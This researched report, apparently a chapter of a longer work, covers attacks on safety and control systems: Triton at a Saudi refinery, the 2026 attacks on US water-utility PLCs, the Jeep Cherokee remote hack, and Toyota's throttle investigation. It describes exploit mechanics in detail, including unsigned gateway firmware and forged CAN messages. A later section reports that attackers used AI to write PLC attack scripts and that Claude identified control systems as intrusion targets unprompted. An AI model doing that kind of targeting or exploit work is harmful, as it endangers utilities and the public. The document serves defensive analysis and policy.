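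This is a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that disables several supposedly separate components at once. The NRC had noted the possibility in 2001 because the three paths used identical hardware and software. Its staff thought a shared software failure "highly unlikely" because Triconex's design and testing were good, but still insisted that reactor owners analyze the risk and provide a different kind of backup where one fault could disable a safety function. The staff were thinking about mistakes, which careful design makes rarer, but such design does much less to deter an intruder who changes the program on purpose.

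Redundancy did help at Petro Rabigh, but only because of flaws in the malware. The FBI attributes the August shutdown to bugs in Triton. If the program had been better written, the redundant copies would have matched and the check comparing them would have found nothing. The practice of stopping whenever something looks wrong also helped, because it turned the bugs into a shutdown that people had to explain. The refinery lost about seventeen days of production as a result, and the June shutdown was misdiagnosed.

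The key switch had a similar weakness. The NRC's guidance called for physically disconnecting the programming computer, but its *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, from a 2012 review of a later Tricon, records that turning the key instead sets two bits that the controller's software reads. The three processors read the switch separately and vote on its position, which protects against a bad contact but not against altered software. CISA found that an infected controller carried out the attacker's commands whatever position the key was in.

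A switch that broke the connection would have let the staff cut off the intruders by turning a key, once they knew about them. It would not have kept the intruders out, because the keys were already at PROGRAM. Keeping the keys at RUN probably would have. Dragos says that position would have greatly reduced the chance of tampering. Dragos also reported that Triton exploited no flaw in Schneider's products, but Schneider later found one. That flaw gave Triton deeper control of a controller after the program had arrived, so it doesn't much weaken the case for keeping the keys at RUN.

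Attackers had altered industrial controllers before Triton. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It spread through Windows computers, including those engineers used to program the controllers that ran the centrifuges, and changed the controllers' logic. It also sent recorded normal readings to the monitoring system, so operators could not see the damage happening on their screens. The plant was not connected to the internet, and the usual explanation is that somebody carried the worm in on a USB drive. Triton targeted the equipment that is supposed to act when operators miss a problem, and as with Stuxnet, the operators' screens showed nothing unusual.

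### Who did it

Iran, which had the clearest motive, was the first suspect. In October 2018 FireEye, the American security firm that the refinery had hired, linked the intrusion to a Russian state body, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics in Moscow. One clue was that someone had been reading public reports about Triton from an internet address registered to the institute. FireEye had high confidence in the link but said it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware.

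The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on October 23, 2020, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reported. On March 24, 2022, prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he and others designed Triton so that the refinery could run unsafely while appearing normal. The indictment does not name the refinery, but Hart Energy reported that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia.

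No court has tested these allegations, but the FBI also names the institute as responsible. The motive is less clear. Russia and Saudi Arabia were on good terms in 2017, and some observers told E&E News that the attackers may have used the refinery for practice.

The indictment also accuses the group of trying and failing in 2018 to break into an American company that ran similar refineries. CERT-EU (2019), the computer security team for the European Union's institutions, relayed a FireEye report that the same attacker had broken into a second industrial site and spent almost a year there before reaching the safety engineers' workstation.

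### One platform or two

Long before Triton, plant owners disagreed about how closely to connect the safety system to the ordinary controls. In an integrated design, both share a network and often a supplier. Dragos lists the benefits as one set of network wiring to install and support, safety readings on the operators' normal screens, and sensor data that each system can use. An integrated design also has fewer hardwired links, so there are fewer terminals to wire wrongly, and engineers don't have to keep two lists of signals in agreement.

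Integration can also improve safety directly. A shutdown system sits idle for months, so a stuck sensor can go unnoticed, much as the dead diode in Białystok did. If the control system receives both its own pressure reading and the safety system's, it can raise an alarm when they diverge.

Connecting a plant's safety system to its control network lets someone who breaks into that network attack the safety system directly. At Petro Rabigh, the same intruders reached both. The safety system adds much less protection if one stolen password gives access to both systems.

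In 2020, LOGIIC, a research consortium of oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security, studied the instruments attached to safety systems. LOGIIC (2021) distinguishes interfaced architectures from integrated ones, in which the safety system has a direct network connection and relays messages between the instruments and the software that manages them. According to a summary in ISA's *Building a Resilient World*, the findings indicate "a pervasive industry-wide security problem". The weaknesses at Petro Rabigh were evidently not unique to that refinery.

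Much of the disagreement goes away when data leaving the safety system is considered separately from commands entering it. Nearly all the benefits of integration come from the outgoing data, which is used for operators' screens, sensor comparisons and records, while the danger comes from the incoming commands. A unidirectional gateway, a device that physically passes data only one way, keeps most of the benefits and blocks the commands. Dragos also describes a cheaper version, a firewall that lets the control network read from the safety system but not write to it.

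With either arrangement, an engineer has to walk to the safety workstation to change the logic. This is inconvenient at a large or remote site, but Dragos notes that safety logic should change much less often than ordinary control logic. Judging by the 2017 attack, the walk is worth the inconvenience. The remaining savings from full integration come mainly from shared equipment and remote programming, which also gave the intruders their route.

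### What the standards require

International standards encourage plants to separate the safety system from the ordinary control system but do not always require it. IEC 61508 covers safety electronics in general and grades protective functions by how often they are allowed to fail. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. If the control system does not meet the safety standard, the safety system must be separate and independent enough that the control system cannot compromise it. A plant can therefore combine the two if both meet the safety standard. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 also requires owners to assess the security risks to the safety system.

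Under the IEC 62443 standards for industrial system security, owners should put safety equipment in its own network zone, separated physically or logically from the rest. A firewall can provide the logical separation if its settings are correct. Petro Rabigh had a firewall in the right place, but it was misconfigured.

The FBI gave stricter advice in 2022. It recommended always keeping safety systems on isolated networks, never connecting engineering workstations to any other network, and sending the safety system's data to other applications only through a one-way gateway. It also recommended locked cabinets, regular audits of the keys, scans of every USB drive, and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is at PROGRAM. Petro Rabigh's operators did get such alarms, so an alarm does little good unless somebody has to respond by turning the key.

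Schneider fixed the flaw in a version of the controller released in June 2018, and its later models have stronger protection. According to the FBI, older versions were still in use in 2022.

Sellers still present redundancy as complete protection. Framatome (2025), which supplies the Tricon to nuclear plants, advertises it as "eliminating single points of failure", which is a fair description of the hardware. Its *TRICON for Turbine Generator Control* now claims more than a billion hours without failure on demand, but neither claim covers resistance to an attacker.

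### Shutdown logic that nobody can reprogram remotely

A plant can also use safety equipment that has no program for an attacker to replace. The simplest example is a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens when the pressure overcomes the force of the spring. For electrical shutdown logic, the German company HIMA has sold process plants a hardwired solid-state system called Planar4.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that the NRC has approved a Westinghouse platform for a small reactor. Westinghouse says the platform uses hardware instead of software. An earlier generation used chips whose circuits an engineer configures, so "hardware" here does not mean relays. A designer can still make a mistake in such a circuit, but the circuit does not accept new programs over a network. Mirion Technologies (2026) offers a reactor protection rack that has one entirely analogue module and sends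 the final shutdown command through separate fixed logic.

Fixed logic is still hard to change, and the simplest versions keep no records and cannot test themselves. At a refinery with hundreds of shutdown conditions, using it for all of them would be expensive. It would be easier to keep programmable controllers for most of them and add fixed trips for the few that could kill people off the site, such as high pressure in a vessel full of toxic gas. An intruder who rewrote every programmable safety controller in the plant still could not block those trips.

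## The 2026 attacks on US water system controllers

In 2026, attackers reached controllers at American water utilities directly over the public internet, whereas the intruders at Petro Rabigh had to get through an office network, a buffer zone and an engineer's PC first. In July, the water utility attackers changed passwords and network addresses in several states, which locked operators out. Some places lost water pressure and some utilities had to run equipment by hand, but officials saw no sign that drinking water had become unsafe.

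### From the April warning to the July attacks

Iranian hackers had attacked water controllers before. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began a campaign that compromised at least 75 PLCs made by Unitronics. The hackers typically left a political message on the operators' screens.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in late February 2026. On April 7, six US agencies, including the FBI, issued a joint warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They reported that since at least March a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting PLCs at government, water and energy sites, probably in response to the war. An American company, Rockwell Automation, made the PLCs. The attackers copied project files, which hold a controller's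 program and settings, and altered the readings on operators' displays. A few victims had to interrupt operations and lost money.

The FBI and its partners updated the warning on July 22, after seeing the group target Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers as well. They added advice on finding malicious changes in code modules that engineers reuse in many places. According to the security company Field Effect, the update also described cases in which attackers had altered PLC code and affected alarms and safety functions.

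The largest known wave came four days later. Vicens (2026), in *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'*, reported for Reuters that attackers had hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on July 26 and 27. By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. That day, the FBI and EPA identified the targeted equipment as two Rockwell models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

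CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. At least 12 states seem to have been involved. The count may include failed attempts, so it doesn't show how many towns had water trouble.

### Controllers on cellular modems

A water utility's wells, storage tanks, pumping stations and sewage stations are spread across a town, and most have no staff on site. A PLC at each site runs the pumps. Connecting the PLC to a cellular modem is a cheap way to let staff check the level in a tank without driving to it. If the modem has a public internet address and passes incoming traffic to the PLC, anyone on the internet can connect to the PLC.

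Exploitable PLCs are easy to find. In 2024, Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech and his colleagues used an automated scanner to find thousands of them around the world, according to *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (Kann and Yamanouchi, 2026).

The attackers in the April warning then ran Rockwell's own programming software on rented servers and connected to the controllers by entering their addresses. They didn't need to write malware like Triton, because the controllers accepted ordinary engineering commands from anyone who could reach them.

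In July, the attackers changed the controllers' passwords, which locked out the utilities' own engineers. They also changed the controllers' network addresses, so operators' screens could no longer get data from them. A controller that runs a pump from a level sensor wired into its own cabinet could keep working, but one that gets the tank level from another site needs the network. This is probably why the FBI and EPA reported that some utilities lost only their view of the equipment while others lost the use of it.

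Some owners did not know their controllers were exposed. CISA (2026) warned on July 30 that operators, equipment vendors and contractors had installed modems that might not appear in any inventory, and that even utilities with mature security should check for them. A routine scan can miss these modems because their addresses belong to the phone company's network, not the utility's.

Contractors also spread the same weakness. The FBI and EPA noted that third parties had supplied several victims with similar network setups. If a contractor installs the same modem and controller with the same settings in thirty towns, an attack that works in one will probably work in the rest. This resembles the common-cause failure of the three Tricon processors, except that the identical equipment is in different towns and has different owners. Investigators have not said whether shared setups explain how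 so many Minnesota systems were compromised in two days.

### Pressure loss, flooding and boil-water notices

Utilities reported loss of pressure and flooding to the FBI, and CISA said the attacks had led to boil-water notices and sustained manual operation. Pressure inside a pipe keeps groundwater out. When it falls, untreated water can seep in through cracks and joints, so a utility may tell people to boil their water before anyone has found contamination.

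In Georgia, parts of Clayton County temporarily lost water. The county's water authority, which serves more than 250,000 people, was investigating a possible cyberattack and had not confirmed that the attackers used a PLC. Columbus Water Works, a utility of similar size, also suffered a breach, but its service continued normally. Minnesota's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change how they used water. Officials saw no indication that any supply there was unsafe to drink, according to SEJ's *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). Officials also reported no evidence of unsafe drinking water from the wider wave of attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* (2026).

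At least one organization noticed discrepancies in the ladder logic at several sites and found that someone had modified its project files. At some plants, a modified program could change how much chlorine goes into the water, so the attackers could have done more harm than they did.

IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports an attack on French supermarkets on October 11 and 12, in which someone altered the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops. This caused fires, damaged equipment and spoiled tens of millions of euros' worth of food. Operators who are locked out of a controller know that something is wrong, but a wrong setting can cause damage before anyone looks.

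### Running the pumps by hand

According to the FBI and EPA, how badly a utility suffered depended on the controller's model, what it supported, whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. A utility can improve only the last of these after the equipment is in place.

Many pump panels have a switch marked Hand, Off and Auto. In Auto, the PLC starts and stops the motor. In Hand, current reaches the motor starter through the switch, bypassing the PLC. Nobody can turn that switch over the internet, so it is an independent layer like the hardwired interlocks on the Therac-20. A "manual" button on a touchscreen looks similar but usually sends its request through the PLC, so it stops working when the PLC does.

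Running a water system by hand takes a lot of labor. Suppose a town uses 400 gallons of water a minute from a 500,000-gallon tank that is half full, and its pump delivers 1,000 gallons a minute. With the pump off, the tank empties in a little over ten hours and the town loses pressure. With the pump on, the tank gains 600 gallons a minute and overflows in about seven hours. Somebody has to visit the pump several times a day, including at night, and more often when demand is uneven. A utility with a dozen such sites needs a crew to do this, and it may no longer employ one.

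Manual operation also bypasses any protection that exists only in the PLC's program. If only the program stops the pump when its supply runs low, the pump can run dry in the Hand position.

The July notices do not name any utilities that have lost the ability to run their systems by hand. The most likely are those that replaced old panels without keeping the hand switches, or that cut the staff who used to make the rounds. Towns that share one contract operator are also at risk, because the operator can be in only one town if an attack hits them all on the same night. Jim Richberg of the security company Fortinet told Food Manufacturing that small utilities make up 81% of US public water systems, and that many lack the expertise to fix their security alone. However, a town with one well and one tank is much easier to run by hand than a city.

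The FBI and EPA recommend that utilities routinely test manual operation. A utility that has never run for a full day with its controllers switched off can't be sure it could do so.

### Who was behind the July attacks

The attackers' identity was still unconfirmed in August. On July 28, Minnesota's IT agency declined to name anyone, but said the timing and methods resembled other incidents that federal agencies had seen. By July 31, investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible. On August 20, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) still described the attackers as suspected Iran-linked groups.

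Iran was the obvious suspect because of the war and the April warning, but the July attacks hit different controllers from the CompactLogix and Micro850 models that the agencies had named in April. The method is also weak evidence of who was responsible, because setting a password on an unprotected controller takes very little skill.

Later findings strengthened the case but did not settle it. On November 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*. The paper traces CyberAv3ngers' move from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. The group's targets included water and energy organizations in the United States and Britain.

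IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that CyberAv3ngers built up more than 65 rented servers over 18 months and loaded them with commercial engineering software. From March to June 2026, the group added tools for another family of industrial equipment to one machine in Switzerland roughly every month. On November 24, 2025, nine servers sent 4,423 probes to 16 organizations, spreading them out to avoid setting off alarms. Because the group used engineers' normal software, its traffic could pass for authorized work.

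This shows that CyberAv3ngers had the means and had prepared for a long time, but not that the group carried out the July 26 attack in Minnesota. France formally blamed a unit of the Revolutionary Guard within a month of the supermarket attack, but on December 2 *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) still attributed the summer's water attacks to "suspected" Iranian hackers.

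### What AI-written scripts changed

On August 19 US agencies published another warning, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026). The attackers use public internet-scanning services to look for exposed Siemens controllers. They then use AI to write scripts built on snap7, a free software library that handles Siemens' protocol. The scripts can read and overwrite a controller's memory and program, and the attackers disguise them as monitoring tools.

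The library and the descriptions of the controllers' flaws were already public. Building a working attack from them used to require someone who understood industrial protocols and had time to test each version on the right controller model. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" and let attackers adapt quickly when defenders responded.

In the August warning, the agencies said they had seen the attackers read from controllers and write to them, and judged that the attackers were probably testing their tools and preparing for later disruption. The agencies reported no resulting damage. They also did not identify the attackers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). The targeted models include Siemens safety controllers, the type of equipment that Triton attacked.

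Two tests by security companies give some idea of how much AI helps. Claroty told Sabin that it had used about $6 worth of AI to recreate, in 28 minutes, six months of manual research on the brand of refrigeration equipment hit in France. Forescout's test was harder. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, reports that Forescout researchers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another made by the same company. The work took hours and ended by disabling the device.

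The tests measured different tasks, and repeating research is easier than doing it the first time. Both companies also sell protection against such attacks. Forescout's result is less reassuring than it sounds, because an intruder who wants to stop a pump may only need to disable the controller, even though doing so would be a failure for one who wants to stay hidden.

AI could have added little to the July method, which needed no special flaw in the controller. It matters more for what an attacker does next. Dragos thought the attackers behind Triton would have had to know the refinery's process in detail to cause deliberate damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that the need for this kind of knowledge has kept such attacks rare and that AI models now supply it. Claw Times relays Dragos's finding that, during a January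 2026 intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, Claude identified the industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them.

CyberAv3ngers seems to be starting to use AI routinely. In October, researchers at the security firm Recorded Future found a gateway to several AI models on servers the group had probably used. They could not say whether AI played a part in the refrigeration attacks. Sean Tufts of Claroty thinks the war accounts for more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI does.

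### Rules, money or disconnection

CISA's first recommendation was to take the controllers off the internet as soon as possible. This would have prevented the July attacks. Software updates alone would do much less, because the attackers used the controllers' intended functions. Siemens likewise found no previously unknown flaw in its products, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026).

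Utilities connected these sites for good reasons, because a pumping station that nobody can monitor remotely may flood without anyone knowing. A utility can keep remote access without leaving the controller open to strangers. The FBI and EPA suggest private cellular networks, which cannot be reached from the public internet, or a secure gateway that checks each user before allowing access. Both options cost money and need someone competent to set them up.

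Advice alone has not persuaded enough owners to take their controllers off the internet. CyberAv3ngers exploited exposed controllers in 2023, and the agencies told owners again in April 2026 to disconnect them. Unit 42 counted about 5,600 internet addresses worldwide with exposed Rockwell equipment that month, according to a blog post by zabuqasem in *Threat Brief*. The attackers still found plenty of targets in July. This is the best argument for mandatory minimum standards, which Jones reports were gaining support in August, along with more funding and better intelligence sharing.

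Richberg agrees that requirements are part of the answer but says they have to come with resources. State or federal money can help at first, but water rates, which the utility often doesn't set, have to cover the cost in the long run. A small utility that gets a rule without money may write a policy and leave the modem in place. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo says attackers move faster than budget cycles and legislation. He doubts that attacks on small utilities amount to a broad threat to the public, but he wants more money spent on defenses.

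The July attacks support a narrow, publicly funded rule requiring every utility to keep its controllers off the public internet and show that it can run without them. An inspector could check that a utility can run without its controllers by watching the staff do it. Checking for exposed controllers would take a visit to each site, because a scan that finds one on a phone network does not reveal which town owns it. Public money would do the most good by paying for these visits, since a utility cannot disconnect a modem it doesn't know about.

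In April, the FBI advised turning the key to Run on controllers that have a key switch. This precaution is free and would probably have protected the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh.

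## The Jeep Cherokee hack and the networked car

In July 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over a mobile phone network, and its maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The Jeep had a cellular modem because a connection was cheap and useful, which is much the same reason water utilities put modems on their pumps. But the Jeep's modem was in its radio, which shared a network with the brakes, the engine and the steering.

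No malicious remote attack on a car is publicly known to have caused a crash. Over the same period, one safety system that relies on computer-controlled brakes saved thousands of lives.

### From steel cables to a shared pair of wires

For most of the twentieth century, a mechanical linkage, usually a steel cable, connected a car's accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. Toyota removed that linkage from the Camry in the 2002 model year, according to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). Sensors now measure the pedal's position, a computer decides how far to open the throttle, and a small motor moves it.

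Carmakers also moved one function after another to computer control. *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, a 2011 paper by Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, estimates that by about 2010 a luxury car had up to 70 computers, known as electronic control units, running tens of millions of lines of code. The paper names the parking brake and steering as the last functions not controlled by computer, and steering was already starting to change.

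These computers need each other's data. The radio gets louder as the car speeds up, and the seat belts tighten when another unit predicts a crash. Seventy units make 2,415 possible pairs, too many to wire separately. Most carmakers therefore adopted the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, which the German supplier Bosch introduced in the 1980s. It is a pair of wires that many units share, and each unit on the bus receives everything the others transmit.

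A CAN message consists mainly of an identifier, which indicates the message's subject and priority, and up to eight bytes of data. On the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, messages with the hexadecimal identifier 04F0 control the turn signals. A first byte of 01 turns on the left signal, and 02 turns on the right. The message has no field for the sender, so a unit that receives it cannot determine from its contents which device sent it.

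Some Jeep messages, such as the one that sets the tachometer, end with a counter, which goes up by one each time, and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the message. The checksum catches messages that electrical noise has garbled, but not forgeries, because the calculation uses no secret and anyone who works out the formula can produce a correct checksum. The researchers who hacked the Jeep found the formula in the software of its parking system.

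None of this was careless when Bosch designed it, because every unit on the bus came from the carmaker and almost nothing outside the car connected to it. The main exception was the diagnostic port, which US law requires and mechanics use. It typically gives direct access to the car's most important buses. Drivers now plug devices into it as well. Ian Foster studied the internet-connected gadgets sold for the port and found that their security was often an afterthought, according to the author note in Foster and Koscher (2015), *Exploring Controller Area Networks*.

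### Control from inside the car, then from outside

In 2010 Karl Koscher and colleagues at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, connected to the internal network of an ordinary family car and sent their own messages. They could falsify the speedometer, stop the engine, and apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did with the pedal.

The main objection was that an attacker who can get inside a car could just as easily cut its brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues, from the same two universities, called this criticism justified and set out to answer it the following year, by looking for ways in that did not require touching the car. They found a working attack in every category they tried:

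- Mechanics connect cars to a Windows computer. An attacker who infects the dealership's equipment can reach each car that comes in for service.
- The CD player could read compressed music files, and a specially altered song took it over when somebody played it.
- The hands-free phone system had flaws that an attacker could exploit over Bluetooth from nearby.
- The car had its own phone number for emergency services. The team called it and played a sound that contained the attack.

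Any of the four, even the CD player, gave control of the whole car. The CD player did so because entertainment systems are also connected to the CAN bus, either to sound warning chimes or show messages, or so that the maker can update every unit by the same route. The team also showed that an attacker with this access could steal the car, track it, or listen to conversations inside it.

The two papers did not name the car or explain the attacks in enough detail to repeat them. Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive and Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, named two other models, a Ford Escape and a Toyota Prius, and explained in repeatable detail how they had attacked them with a laptop connected inside the car. The industry responded as it had in 2010. Toyota said it was concerned about hacking from a wireless device outside the vehicle and believed its systems were secure against it. So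 the pair looked for a car they could attack from a distance. They compared the designs of many models and picked the Jeep, partly because they could afford it.

### From the phone network to the steering

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the attack in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

The Jeep's entertainment unit, Uconnect, had a modem on Sprint's cellular network. It ran a service that let programs on the same computer call each other's functions. The service required no password because programs on one machine are normally trusted, but it could also be reached over the cellular connection, on port 6667. One of its functions, "execute", ran any command it received, so an attacker could take over the unit with four lines of code.

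Any Sprint device in the country could contact any other, though computers elsewhere on the internet could not reach them. Valasek and Miller had assumed that Sprint would block contact between customers' devices, and had bought second-hand miniature cell towers to get around this. But Valasek could reach the Jeep in St. Louis from Pittsburgh without them, using an ordinary Sprint connection.

At this point an attacker could track the car, turn up the radio, disable its knobs and set the fan, but could not control the driving functions. The closest thing the Jeep had to a barrier between its radio and its brakes was a second chip in the path to the CAN bus. The entertainment unit's main processor was not connected to the bus, so it passed requests to this chip, which was connected but would send only a fixed set of messages.

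The barrier failed because the main processor could update the gateway chip's software, and the chip did not check for a digital signature showing that the new software came from the maker. Valasek and Miller wrote a modified version that forwarded any message they liked. Updates were supposed to come from a USB stick, so they had to find a way to install theirs without one. Installation took about 25 seconds and restarted the unit, which a driver might notice. Understanding the chip took several weeks and was the hardest part of the project.

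A signature check would have stopped this method, but perhaps not the attack. The pair noticed what looked like memory errors in the gateway's code, which might have given them another way in, but they did not need to try it.

The Jeep had two CAN buses, and the radio was on both. One of them linked 19 modules, among them the anti-lock brakes, the power steering, the transmission and the engine controller. What an attacker could do there depended on the kind of message:

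| Function | How the attack works | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turn signals, door locks, tachometer | Imitates everyday messages | None reported |
| Engine | Runs a mechanic's test that shuts off a fuel injector | Low speed only |
| Brakes | Starts the procedure for bleeding the brakes, so the pedal does nothing | Low speed only |
| Steering | Silences the parking system with a diagnostic message, then imitates it | Low speed only |

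Most of the receiving units ignore diagnostic messages above 5 to 10 miles per hour, which limited the speed at which attacks using those messages worked. The Jeep also had a second defence. When Valasek and Miller sent false messages to apply the brakes, the real collision-prevention system kept sending messages not to. The Jeep's brake unit detected the contradiction and switched collision prevention off, whereas the Prius had acted on whichever message came more often.

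These checks deserve some credit. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates reports of software flaws, also said that the vehicles' safety systems reduce the danger without removing it. But the checks are themselves software. Valasek and Miller suggested in 2015 that an attacker might forge the speed reading, and in 2016, with a laptop plugged into the Jeep, they found ways to turn the wheel at higher speeds.

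The hack was dangerous even without control of the steering. In the demonstration for *Wired* that made the research famous, the pair disabled the transmission on the road and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

The steering attack was possible only because the Jeep could park itself, which requires a computer to control the steering. Collision braking and lane keeping likewise let a computer control the brakes and steering. Each new driver-assistance feature adds a command that an attacker might also send.

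### The recall and the blocked port

Valasek and Miller told Fiat Chrysler in October 2014 that the service was exposed. In March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram the gateway chip, and in May that the full attack worked over the phone network. The company released corrected software on July 16, five days before the *Wired* article, and announced the recall on July 24.

The company never conceded that there was a defect. It wrote in its filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), that it was acting to protect its customers, and that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle and a long time to write the code. The researchers did need a Jeep to practice on, but the claim is misleading because their finished attack worked on other Jeeps without physical access. They also pointed out that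 one infected car could search for and infect others, and begged readers not to try it.

Nobody outside the company knew how many cars were exposed, so Valasek and Miller estimated the number by scanning Sprint's network and applying a method biologists use to count fish. The fewer fish that turn up in more than one catch, the larger the population is likely to be. The researchers found 2,695 vehicles and 21 duplicates, which suggested a total of between 292,000 and 471,000. The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles, so the true number was probably several times their estimate.

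The two remedies took effect at very different speeds. Sprint blocked the port on July 22, according to Fiat Chrysler, or July 24, according to the researchers, which ended the long-range danger for every car at once. Attackers could still reach a car over its own Wi-Fi from about 30 meters, if its owner was among the roughly 3% who paid for that feature, or through a miniature cell tower close by.

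The software update had to be installed by hand. Fiat Chrysler posted USB sticks to owners, who could plug them in themselves or ask a dealer to do it. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the company had dealt with 537,305 vehicles, or 38%, by late October 2015 and 1,397,612, or nearly 99%, by July 2017. Without the block, a large part of the fleet would have stayed open to attack for a year or more after the details became public.

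### Has anyone crashed a car this way?

More than fifteen years after the first demonstration, there is no public record of a malicious remote attack that caused a crash. The FBI warned drivers about the danger in March 2016, in IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, but the example it gave was the research on the Jeep.

Lack of motive is probably the best explanation for the absence of known criminal attacks like this one. The Jeep attack followed three years of work by two specialists, who had paid more than $6,700 for the mechanics' equipment alone, and a criminal would earn nothing by crashing a stranger's car. A government at war might have a motive. Developing such an attack probably also takes less time and money now, if Forescout's experience of using AI to adapt attacks between industrial controllers is any guide.

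The record could also be incomplete. NASA's engineers noted in 2011 that the Toyotas they studied had no way to capture what the software had been doing before an incident. Valasek and Miller mention that attacking the gateway chip's memory without rewriting its software would leave no forensic evidence. An attack could be mistaken for driver error if it affected one car, but not if it affected thousands.

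Thieves exploit the CAN bus to steal cars. In a method that security researchers described in 2023, the thief pulls out a headlight, connects a small device to the wiring behind it, and sends the message that normally means the car has recognized its key. The doors unlock and the engine starts because CAN messages have no sender field, so the receiving units cannot detect that this one came from the headlight wiring. The Jeep attack relied on the same weakness, though this method requires physical access to the car.

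### What the computers prevented

The benefits of computer control are much easier to measure, and the best example is electronic stability control. When a car starts to skid, it turns more or less than the driver is steering. The computer compares the angle of the steering wheel with the rotation of the car, brakes one wheel to pull the car back into line, and cuts engine power if necessary. A driver can't brake a single wheel, because the pedal works all the brakes together. Drivers often don't notice the intervention.

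The United States required electronic stability control on new light vehicles from September 2011. In *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, Webb (2025) compared 136 models before and after the system went from unavailable to standard, with no other important change at the same time. Webb found that it cut the risk of a single-vehicle crash that begins with a rollover by 47.7%, based on police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 and adjusted for speed and vehicle type.

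The abstract also reports a 51.6% reduction in the odds, not the risk, but the figure looks like a mistake. The model's coefficient of -0.6621 means that the odds with stability control are 51.6% of the odds without it. That is a reduction of 48.4%, which agrees much better with the main result.

Stability control should most affect rollovers that begin a crash, so its effect on all crashes is smaller. In an early evaluation from 2007, NHTSA found that it reduced all fatal crashes by 28% for light trucks and vans and by 14% for cars, though the reduction for cars was not statistically significant. All police-reported crashes fell by 10% for light trucks and vans and by 8% for cars.

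Even so, *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that the system saved 1,949 American lives in 2015 and more than 7,000 over the five years. The annual number rose every year as older cars left the road. These figures come from a model, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to change the comparison with remote attacks.

The comparison is a little unfair to critics of connected cars. Stability control needs computers that can work the brakes and communicate with the engine, but it does not need a modem. Cars with no outside connection would have saved the same 7,000 lives, so those lives are evidence for computer control but don't bear on whether the radio should be on the same wires as the steering. The modem has its own benefits, such as calling for help after a crash, finding a stolen car and delivering software repairs. Most of these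 would still be possible with a much stricter gateway than the Jeep's.

### Toyota and the accelerator that nobody could reproduce

The biggest argument about car software was over a possible malfunction, not an attack. In the 2000s a growing number of Toyota owners complained that their cars had sped up by themselves. Toyota recalled cars whose floor mats could trap the accelerator and others whose pedals could stick. Whether the electronic throttle was also to blame became a national controversy, and NHTSA asked NASA to investigate.

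NASA's team had access to the source code, the design drawings and the engineers, as well as cars bought from owners who had complained. NHTSA received 426,911 complaints about all makes from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 9,698 concerned unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyotas. Complaints rose with publicity, but they did not rise across Toyota's range when the electronic throttle arrived.

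The team found two ways the electronics might, in theory, open the throttle wide without recording a fault. One required two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, in the right order and each within a narrow range of resistance. The investigators found that the first fault had already occurred in one owner's pedal, caused by a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that grows out of tin plating. NHTSA searched data from 188 cars for evidence that a second fault had followed and found none.

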